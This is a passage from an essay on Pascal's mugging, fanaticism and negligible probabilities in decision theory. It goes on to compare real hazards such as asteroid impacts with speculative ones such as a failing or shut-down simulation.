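The stranger is almost certainly lying. But suppose the probability that the threat is real is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability hardly reduces it, so the expected deaths are still beyond imagining. Treating complicated stories as less likely doesn't solve the problem. The usual formal version of that idea halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it as a computer program. A short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3,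 so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retells the story with smaller numbers and with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers a deal: Pascal hands over his wallet now and gets a reward tomorrow. Pascal maximises expected value and thinks two happy days are exactly twice as good as one. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. He gives a probability of 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) to the mugger's having magic powers, and 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to his having them and keeping whatever promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Pascal's expected gain, in happy days, is:

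10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

So Pascal hands over his wallet. A lower credence would not have helped, because the mugger could have answered 10⁻³⁰ with a promise of 10³² days. The mugger gets Pascal to state a probability by asking whether it is at least *possible* that he is telling the truth. Pascal has to agree that it is, just as everyone has to agree with step 1 about C.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, respond with "many muggers", a relative of the many-gods objection. They argue that Pascal might equally miss out on some other fantastic reward by giving his wallet away. But the possibilities have to match almost perfectly, because the mugger's promise multiplies any difference between them by 10¹⁸. The other responses change Pascal's credence, his values or his decision rule.

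### Credence that falls as the promise grows

Early in Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping an ordinary promise. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal says the chance of being paid that much is far lower. This is sensible, and he loses only because he later assigns the same probability to every promise the mugger might make.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a principled reason for the probability to fall as the number of lives grows. Few people can decide the fate of a huge number of others. If one person controls what happens to a million, someone picked at random from the group has only about a 1 in a million chance of being that person. When the mugger doubles the number of lives, the chance that you have that much influence halves, so the expected number of lives at stake stays the same. You then have to judge only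 how good the mugger's evidence is.

Yudkowsky describes a problem with this *leverage penalty* in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, a number with 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, and you give the offer a probability of one in a googolplex. Even if the mugger then tears open the sky and shows you the button that would save them, you have to refuse. Overcoming such a low prior would take about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than human senses can deliver. Even if they could, it would always be more likely that your brain had malfunctioned and imagined the scene. By the same reasoning, a physicist would have to reject a simple theory that fits all the data if it implied that we could have a googolplex descendants.

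The leverage penalty causes less trouble with numbers as large as physics suggests. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its future depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, which a person's eyes provide in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky finds the penalty unsatisfying but knows of nothing better.

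Hiller and Hasan show that Pascal may still have to pay the mugger even if his credence falls as the promised reward grows. Their Pascal thinks a promise of *x* happy days has a 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000) chance of being kept, so the expected reward from any particular promise is less than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising *x* days is 1/2ˣ. The mugger then announces that whenever he would promise *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently make the same promise, which cancels the 1/2ˣ. Each possible value of *x* now adds an amount that approaches a millionth of a day as *x* grows, and there are infinitely many values, so the total expected reward is infinite. It stays infinite even if Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the colleagues are so implausible. He can escape by choosing a credence that falls exponentially, but his only reason would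 be that he doesn't want to pay.

Karnofsky's version starts with restaurant reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews that average 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews that average 5, because three reviews are little evidence. One beer-rating website deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88.

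The same method works on estimates of how much good an action does. Karnofsky measures the value of actions in units such that, before seeing an estimate, you expect an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. Someone then tells you that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. If both follow a bell curve, Bayes' theorem says to average the two figures and weight each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

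(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. The mugger therefore deserves less attention as he promises more.

This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X/2, which rises with X, so the formula penalises large claims only when the support for them is poor. The other is that the prior is a bell curve, which gives a value above 10 a probability of less than 1 in 10²³. That probability may be too low, since a few actions, such as the campaign that wiped out smallpox, have done enormously more good than a typical one. Karnofsky admits that any particular prior is hard to justify, and he trusts his intuition about such cases more than his formula.

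In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for his own mistakes in judging tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell which are which. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever he guesses about a particular mugger. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶ and the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, the deal looks worth 1.5 days but is worth only 0.75, less than the wallet. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰ and the mugger raises the offer to 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to match, the deal is worth about 7,500 days. So Pascal should plan to refuse muggers who look relatively honest and accept offers from those who look least honest. Allowing for error changes how large a promise must be to justify giving up the wallet, but some promises are still large enough.

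### A limit on value

Perhaps additional happy days are worth less and less, and their total value can never pass some upper limit. Pascal then keeps his wallet if the limit is low enough, which at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ means below 10¹⁶ times the value of one happy day. Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high limit can still lead to choices that look fanatical.

A low limit on value has odd effects even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, suppose that 10 billion years of happy life already come very close to the limit. They compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and two hours of misery for tails. With such a limit, the extra happy years are worth almost nothing, so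 the first bet is better. A person should therefore give up a 50% chance of nearly 10⁸⁰ more happy years to avoid a 50% chance of one more hour of misery.

A limit on how bad things can get is worse than a limit on how good they can get. If a year of suffering for 10 billion people is close to the limit, it could be right to risk the same suffering for 10⁸⁰ people to give one person a second enjoyable day. This matters for C because people who worry about catastrophes are worried about very bad outcomes.

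A limit also makes the value of our actions depend on distant events. Suppose we could greatly improve the lives of a billion very poor people. If enough good things had already happened in other galaxies, the universe would be near the limit, and helping those people would have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas find this deeply implausible.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The third way out is a negligibility threshold, a probability below which we ignore an outcome whatever its stakes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to solve a puzzle about the St. Petersburg game. In this game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ..., or 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is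 infinite. Yet three games in four pay $4 or less, and hardly anyone would pay much to play.

People who favored this solution have disagreed widely about where to set the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he estimated as the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a danger such men ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The mathematician Émile Borel thought one in a million was negligible for an individual, but lowered the figure to 10⁻¹⁵ for humanity as a whole. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 2019. Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's. The difference hardly matters in the St. Petersburg game, which Buffon would value at about $13 by counting the first 13 tosses, and Monton at about $50 by counting 50. But it matters a great deal for catastrophes, because Buffon would ignore a risk of 2 in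 100 million, the limit that Dar and his colleagues calculated for RHIC, while Monton would take it into account.

Monton's threshold would only narrowly let Bostrom's Pascal reject the mugger's offer. Pascal's credence that the mugger has powers and will keep his promise is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below the threshold, but his credence that the mugger has powers at all is 10⁻¹⁵, which is above it.

The larger difficulty is the *partition problem*, which is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and the risk of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold, so we have to take it seriously. But someone could list a thousand ways for the catastrophe to happen, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Each is below the threshold, so if we judge them one at a time, we ignore the whole risk. Dividing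 the risk into years has the same effect. A risk of 1 in 2 million per year is below the threshold, but over a century it adds up to about 1 in 20,000.

Requiring the coarser description does not always work, as an example in *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) shows. Two commanders each want to test a missile, and may do so only if they can ignore the risk of killing civilians. The rule lets them ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. Doris's has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people inside and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101. The rule therefore forbids Boris to fire but allows Doris to. Their situations are different, and each commander has described the outcomes correctly.

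If we lower the threshold whenever there are more outcomes to consider, the rule can forbid a test just because a prize was added. Suppose a third commander's missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray, which is low enough for the rule to let him fire. Someone then offers him a prize, picked at random from a thousand different ones, if the test goes well. Each prize has a probability of about 0.1%, so the threshold must drop below that or he will ignore all of them. The chance of a malfunction is then above the new threshold, so the rule forbids the test.

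Two of Barrington's other cases bear directly on catastrophes. In one, a clinician can choose between a vaccine dose with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and a dose with a 1 in a million chance. If risks below 1 in 500,000 count as zero, the clinician has no reason to prefer the safer dose. In the other, someone has fitted your car with a device that will set off all the world's nuclear weapons if you hit a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting one is small enough to ignore in a normal car, you may ignore it in this one too.

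Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, which they call *tail discounting*. We give almost no weight to a bad outcome if the probability of things turning out *at least that badly*, rather than the probability of that outcome alone, is below the threshold. We do the same for very good outcomes. This handles the list of a thousand scenarios, because their combined probability is 1 in 10,000 however we divide them up. But the rule gives absurd results close to the threshold. We must rate a chance just above the threshold of improving one life at least as highly as a chance just below it of improving 10⁸⁰ lives, even if the two chances differ by less than a trillionth of a percent.

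A more careful formulation also seems unlikely to help. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule either still leads to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary between situations does not avoid this dilemma.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show why it is so hard to accept either a limit on value or a threshold below which probabilities are ignored. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and continues in this way, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

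| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but a person who accepts them all gives up a certain year for a ticket that almost certainly won't work. A theory of value therefore has to have at least one of three unattractive features:

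- *Recklessness*: for any good outcome you could have for certain, and any probability above zero, there is some larger reward that would be worth more at that probability.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, although A is not better than C.

Recklessness, stated for harms instead of benefits, is the premise that large enough stakes make up for any probability, however small. Pascal and the defender of step 4 both rely on it. Putting a limit on value and ignoring probabilities below some threshold are forms of timidity.

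A second example from Beckstead and Thomas makes timidity harder to accept, though it may seem the least bad of the three because it is easy to imagine refusing one of the devil's trades. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers a change that would let it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of a fault that would reduce the number saved to 999. With a second change, it would save 100,000 people, or 998 if the fault occurred. After a thousand such changes, it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if there is a fault. On a timid theory of this kind, the final machine is no better than the first. But each change looks clearly worthwhile, since at worst the machine saves one fewer person in the unlikely case of a fault.

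The remaining option is to reject transitivity, which Beckstead and Thomas mention but do not explore. You could then accept every trade and still prefer your original ticket to the last one. But you might pay the devil to get the original back, and he could offer you the same trades again.

### The case for following expected value

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they usually call *fanaticism*. Kosonen credits Hayden Wilkinson with deriving it from two modest principles. The first, *stochastic dominance*, is that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one. The second, *separability*, is that if we can't affect what happens on a distant planet, our uncertainty about it should not change our choices here.

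Kosonen presents a simple form of the argument, and it works even with convenient numbers. You can create one happy life for certain, or take a 10% chance of creating 11. On a distant planet, there is a 10% chance of no happy lives and a 9% chance of each number from 1 to 10. Suppose your gamble succeeds in exactly the cases in which that planet has none. The totals for the two planets are:

| Total happy lives | If you choose the certain life | If you choose the gamble |
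|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The only difference is that the gamble moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best, so it is better by stochastic dominance. Separability implies that it is also better when we leave the distant planet out. The same construction works for any probability. For a chance of about one in a million, the distant planet would have anywhere from none to a million happy lives, and the gamble would offer 1,000,001.

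One reply is that the two principles, stochastic dominance and full separability, conflict. Kosonen describes a proof by Russell that uses the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes. It compares two copies of the game with two copies of a slightly worse version, in which every prize is one life smaller. Together, the principles imply that the better pair is preferable. But the games can be linked to the same coins so that both pairs always give the same total. For instance, where the better games give 2 + 2 lives, the worse ones give 1 + 3. So the two principles cannot both be true. A defender can limit separability to prospects that are independent of ours, which removes this contradiction and still leads to fanaticism, but the restriction needs its own justification.

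Fanatics can also lose money predictably. Because the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, a fanatic prefers playing it to any finite prize. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for a version that pays out in extra life. Whatever they learn they have won, they will pay $100 to exchange it for a new game. They can foresee this, so they will pay $50 beforehand to make the exchange impossible. This leaves them with the same ticket and $50 less than if they had turned down both offers. Kosonen notes that it is debatable whether puzzles about infinitely many outcomes tell us much about finite choices, and the mugger's offer is finite.

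Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* raises a more practical objection. If fanaticism is true, given some minimal assumptions, any chance of infinite value is better than any certain finite good. Since we can't be 100% sure that infinite value is impossible, fanaticism implies that we ought to spend our lives looking for slight differences in the probability of achieving it. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if those differences always cancelled out exactly.

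In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao defends following expected value by looking at a long series of decisions instead of a single one. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want the whole series to follow expected value, because gains and losses tend to even out. This helps answer Hansson's complaint that a single rare event doesn't average out, but it works much better for ordinary risks than for the mugger. A person who accepted an offer like the mugger's every second for a century would accept about 3 billion, and the chance that even one paid off would still be about 3 in 10 million.

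Christian Tarsney's position, as Kosonen describes it, is less demanding, because it requires only that people obey stochastic dominance. If we are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the universe contains, an option with a higher expected value will usually dominate, as the gamble did above. That makes it irrational to ignore ordinary risks. When the higher expected value comes from a tiny chance of a vast reward, dominance is harder to achieve, so people are often permitted to refuse the option. Tarsney's position fits most people's judgments better than the alternatives, although it can still require a fanatical choice in some cases.

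### Which cases are Pascalian?

Many people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal to enormous stakes, which Yudkowsky says makes him regret inventing the phrase. In *Pascal's Muggle* he argues that high stakes don't make a probability low, and that Pascal's Wager fails because its probability is low. A doctor's warning that an operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient involves high stakes, but it isn't a Pascal's mugging because 10% is not a tiny probability.

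Small probabilities don't make a case Pascalian either. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet pilots still train for engine failure. Their training would be worthwhile even if each aircraft carried ten people instead of three hundred. By contrast, if the mugger in Bostrom's story promised only a week of happiness in return for the wallet, even Pascal would refuse. This suggests testing a case by asking whether it would still justify acting if the stakes were of a size we meet in ordinary life. A Pascalian case would not, because it rests entirely on the size of the stakes.

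When we apply the test to a catastrophe C, we have to use the right probability, because the probability that C will happen is usually far higher than the probability that one person's work will prevent it. Suppose C has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century, and 10,000 people working on it could reduce that chance by a tenth. The whole programme then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing C. The average worker's share of that is 1 in 10 million, which looks Pascalian, but with 8 billion lives at stake it amounts to 800 lives saved in expectation. If C threatened only 8 million people, the whole programme would still save 8,000 lives in expectation.

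If each of the 10,000 applied a negligibility threshold of one in a million to their own contribution, nobody would do the work, even though it is worth doing. This is the partition problem applied to people instead of scenarios. Barrington mentions philosophers who have used such thresholds to argue that a person may leave voting to others, because one vote is so unlikely to decide the result. But in a close election with 20 million voters, one vote might have roughly a 1 in 20 million chance of deciding who governs all of them, and the larger the country, the more people benefit if it does.

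Now suppose that C has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and that the programme would certainly prevent it. With 8 billion lives at stake, the programme would save 0.000008 lives in expectation, and nobody would fund it. With Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, it would save 100. The case for the programme then depends entirely on how many future people we count, and a critic can fairly call that Pascalian.

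Adding risks together can also overstate the case for acting on a small probability. Over 50,000 car journeys, a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash on each one becomes a 1 in 200 chance, which is a good reason to wear a seat belt every time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that this is why wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but denies that the same reasoning justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of some very large payoff. The seat belt case is different because the driver will face the same danger thousands of times and wearing the belt takes almost no effort.

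The source of a tiny probability also matters. The estimated chance of an aircraft engine failing is based on millions of hours of flight. Pascal based his 10⁻¹⁶ on his impression of a man in an alley, and as Russell points out, the offer would have been bad if the right figure had been 10⁻¹⁹. Nobody can judge a stranger's honesty that precisely. Someone who knows only that C has not been proved impossible has even less to go on, and can't say whether its probability is nearer to 10⁻² or 10⁻²⁰. They can keep the expected value high only by raising the stakes whenever a critic suggests a lower probability, as the mugger did with Pascal.

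## Asteroids, a failing simulation and other hazards compared

For some hazards, people know a good deal more than that nobody has proved them impossible. Five questions help to bring out how much more:

1. Has it happened?
2. Is there a base rate?
3. Has anyone described a mechanism that is consistent with known science?
4. Could evidence raise or lower the estimate?
5. Is there an action that reduces the risk and has no equal opposing possibility?

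The answers to questions 1 to 4 help us estimate how likely the hazard is. Question 5 matters separately, because there may be nothing useful we can do about a hazard even if it is quite likely.

### Asteroid impact

Asteroids have hit the Earth many times. About 66 million years ago, one roughly 10 kilometres wide struck what is now Mexico and probably caused the mass extinction that killed most of the dinosaurs. In 1908 a much smaller object flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest. In 2013 one about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass.

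Astronomers estimate how often this happens from craters, from fireballs and from the number of asteroids in orbits near ours. The averages are roughly these:

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 100 years | broken windows and injuries |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | a city or a region |
| 1 km | 500,000–700,000 years | effects around the world |
| 10 km | 100 million years or more | mass extinction |

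Surveys can improve on these averages, because an asteroid's orbit is predictable once astronomers have found it. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids more than 1 km wide and estimates that about 50 are still missing, so the search is about 95% complete. For asteroids over 140 metres, 11,373 have been found and about 14,000 are missing, so the search is 45% complete. In February 2026, Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, said that about 40% of some 25,000 of these had been found (The Washington Times, 2026). Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth* reports that about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres have been found.

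Suppose an asteroid wider than 1 km hits Earth every 600,000 years on average. Before anyone had searched for them, the chance of an impact in any century was about 1 in 6,000. None of the asteroids found so far is on course to hit us in the next hundred years. If the 5% not yet found are as dangerous as the rest, the chance for this century is now about 1 in 110,000. The estimate fell because we now know where most of these asteroids are going. For asteroids over 140 metres, the same calculation lowers the chance only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 360.

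The European Space Agency (ESA) also keeps a list of known objects that might hit the Earth. ESA's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) puts the number at 1,905. According to ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*, most are very small, and their chances of hitting us in the next hundred years are typically much lower than 1%. Astronomers cannot rule out these impacts, but they worry little about them because they can estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do.

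Their methods have also passed some direct tests. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024 astronomers discovered four small objects in space and tracked them until they hit the Earth. They found none before impact in 2025, which ESA attributes to chance, since small objects are hard to spot and only a few are found in time each year.

### How one estimate rose and collapsed

A telescope in Chile first observed asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4* (2026) records that the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, the network's threshold for issuing a warning, in late January 2025. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), it was the first asteroid to trigger a warning. The estimate peaked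 at 3.1% and was far below 1% by late February.

The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026. The new measurements reduced that chance to zero. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that the asteroid will miss by 21,200 km.

When an asteroid is going to pass fairly close to the Earth, better observations usually make an impact look more likely before ruling it out, as they did in this case. At first, astronomers can only say that on a certain date the asteroid will be somewhere along a very long line that passes through the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if the line is 1.27 million km long and every point on it is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on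 it, the chance rises to about 3.2%. If they shorten it again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

The drop doesn't show that the 3.1% estimate was a mistake. A 1 in 32 chance of an impact means a 31 in 32 chance of a miss, so astronomers should have expected further observations to bring the figure down to zero. If they gave many asteroids a 1 in 32 chance and none ever hit, that would be evidence of a mistake.

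### Pushing an asteroid aside

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. DART was travelling at about 14,000 miles per hour. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about half an hour.

A small push is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by 2 cm per second would move it about 6,300 km over ten years, roughly the Earth's radius, even ignoring further effects on its orbit. But one successful test does not give us a working defence. The Washington Times reported that, according to officials, humanity currently had no way to deflect the asteroids it had not tracked.

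In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. This is a reason for caution about keeping powerful deflection systems ready for use, but a much weaker objection to telescopes. An attacker might use a catalogue of asteroids to choose a weapon, but other countries could use the same catalogue to notice that an asteroid had changed course, and they would have years to respond.

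### The simulation argument

A fault in a simulated universe sounds like a hazard that someone invented to make a point. But there is a serious argument that we may live in a simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three claims is true:

- Almost no civilisation like ours survives long enough to develop extremely powerful computers.
- Almost no civilisation that does so runs many detailed simulations of people like its ancestors.
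- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom first considers how much computing power such a civilisation could have. A computer the size of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. One such computer could therefore do this in a second using at most about a millionth of its power.

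Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that reach this stage, *g* the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and *N* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people like us who live in simulations is then:

*fgN* / (*fgN* + 1)

If *f* and *g* are both 1% and *N* is a million, *fgN* is 100, and about 99% of people like us live in simulations. If *N* is even larger, that fraction can be small only if *f* or *g* is tiny.

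The argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. It also assumes that if most people like us live in simulations, and we have no evidence about whether we do, we should think we probably do. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The philosopher Preston Greene writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that Bostrom recommends dividing our confidence among the three claims, which gives a probability of about 1 in 3 that we live in a simulation.

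Even if 1 in 3 is far too high, it comes from an argument about computers and civilisations, not from our inability to disprove the idea. But to find the chance that a fault destroys our world this century, we would have to multiply the chance that we live in a simulation by the chance that such a simulation would break down this century and stay broken. Bostrom's argument gives us no way to estimate the second number.

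### Malfunction and shutdown

*Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) distinguishes between a defect in the simulation's software or hardware and a decision to switch it off. This matters because a decision has reasons that we can at least guess at. A simulator might run out of computing power, lose interest, or get the answer the simulation was meant to provide.

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, rank ten ways a simulation could end, from most to least probable. An overloaded computer comes first, accumulated glitches or viruses fourth, and an accident such as a power cut seventh. They think a careful operator would remove most bugs in early runs, so glitches would build up mainly in unattended simulations. They admit that it is very difficult to learn about the outside world from inside a simulation, and their ranking consists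 of guesses about that world.

We can't estimate how often simulations fail from our own history, because it may include only faults that were neither fatal nor repaired. A fatal fault would leave nobody to record it. A repaired fault might also leave no record because, as Bostrom points out, the operators could edit the memories of anyone who had noticed it, or go back a few seconds and rerun that part.

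Turchin and colleagues describe an experiment that looked for one such fault. Cosmic rays sometimes cause errors in computer memory. If these errors came from radiation in the simulators' world, moving the computer within our world should not change the error rate. But the rate fell significantly when the computer was in a shielded underground bunker, so the errors apparently came from radiation here. This is evidence against one unusual kind of simulation, but it has hardly any bearing on the others.

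### Greene's case against looking

Some physicists have suggested that a simulated universe might leave traces in the energies of cosmic rays, because the simulators would have to divide space into a grid. Greene argues that looking for such traces may be too dangerous.

He compares testing whether we are in a simulation to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. You learn very little if the gun doesn't fire, and you die if it does. A simulation could produce any observations, so an experiment could give us strong evidence that we are in one but only weak evidence that we aren't.

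The danger in the second case is that the simulators might switch the simulation off. Suppose they are historians who want to know what caused the First World War, and they run thousands of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. If the people in one of these simulations discover that they are simulated, they may start to behave differently from real people. That run is then useless to the historians, who may end it. Greene notes that programmers today usually stop and restart a faulty program because this is simpler and safer than modifying it.

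He concludes that running an experiment that might destroy the world is irrational unless the chance of destruction is exceedingly small, and that knowledge alone may not be worth the risk. We would not allow a collider experiment that was unlikely to find anything but might annihilate us if it found something.

Greene doesn't estimate the risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 3 chance that we live in a simulation, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experiment would then reveal it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the simulators would respond by ending the simulation. The overall risk would be 1 in 30,000, or about 270,000 expected deaths, which is far too many for a physics experiment. But the last two numbers are made up, and lower ones would make the risk negligible.

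Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that the simulators would expect us to be curious, because every civilisation probably wonders at some stage whether it lives in a simulation, and a simulation without that stage would be a poor copy. This is a good answer to anyone who worries about philosophical discussion. It is less effective against Greene, who accepts that people in an unsimulated world would discuss the idea too. They could also run the same experiments, but would never get a genuine positive result.

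A faulty experiment might convince everyone in an unsimulated world that they lived in a simulation, and historians there might want to know what would happen next. The discovery might also have little effect on ordinary life, since people would still have jobs, wars and a changing climate to deal with. Simulators who suspected that they were simulated themselves would be particularly interested in what happens to a society that finds out, and might switch off simulations in which nobody looked for evidence of being simulated.

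Greene denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's Wager, because it involves no infinite values and describes a specific possibility supported by current computing practice. He is right that this is more than a bare possibility, but the support is very thin, because it assumes that beings who can simulate a universe treat their programs as we treat ours. He compares the hope that our simulators would upload us to paradise to "speculative theology", and predictions about when they would switch us off are not much better. Anyone who takes Greene's possibility seriously should take the curious simulators seriously too.

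The philosopher Bradford Saad thinks that simulation shutdown is a neglected risk and that we shouldn't assume nothing can be done about it (*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, 2023). But he also suggests that triggering a shutdown might be a last resort if we faced something even worse, so it isn't certain that we should always want to make a shutdown less likely.

### What could anyone do about a bug?

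A bug in the simulation is even harder to reason about than a shutdown, where we can at least argue about what the simulators want. We know nothing about the program, the computer or the laws of physics in the world that contains it. We couldn't repair the computer from inside the simulation, and any shelter we built would be part of it.

Turchin and colleagues think overload is the most likely way for a simulation to end, so perhaps we could avoid triggering the bug by using fewer computers. That would help only if our computers put a heavy load on the simulators' machine, and Bostrom thinks they would not, because today's computing power is negligible by the standards of anyone able to simulate us. It is also unclear whether simulations within simulations would have to run out of resources. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, took a theorem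 about programs that can run copies of themselves and applied it to whole universes. He found that simulations need not get weaker at each level, and that an endless chain of them is mathematically consistent (Santa Fe Institute, *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*, 2025). We can't learn from this how much memory any particular simulator has, but it removes one reason to be confident that heavy computing is the danger.

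Programs can also crash for reasons unrelated to load, such as when a number gets too large, a value falls to zero, or the program reaches a line it has never run before. Switching off half the world's computers might prevent such a crash or cause one, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The same is true of building a telescope, holding an election or doing nothing. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Even if we were certain that we lived in a simulation, the possibility of a bug would give us no reason to choose one action over another.

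### A supposed proof that we are not in a simulation

If someone could prove that the universe isn't a simulation, premise 1 would be false for this hazard. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claimed to prove that it isn't.

Faizal and colleagues start from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent set of rules that a computer could list, and that is powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that a complete theory of physics would have to include such rules, so some physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, might be impossible to derive by any calculation. They conclude that reality must include something beyond calculation. Since a simulation consists entirely of calculation, they call the simulation hypothesis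 "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, an independent response, identifies the main mistake. A computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about where they lead. In Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. No method can tell us, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a cheap laptop can compute each step in turn for as long as it keeps running. Gödel's theorem limits what we can prove about a universe like this, but it doesn't prevent anyone from simulating it.

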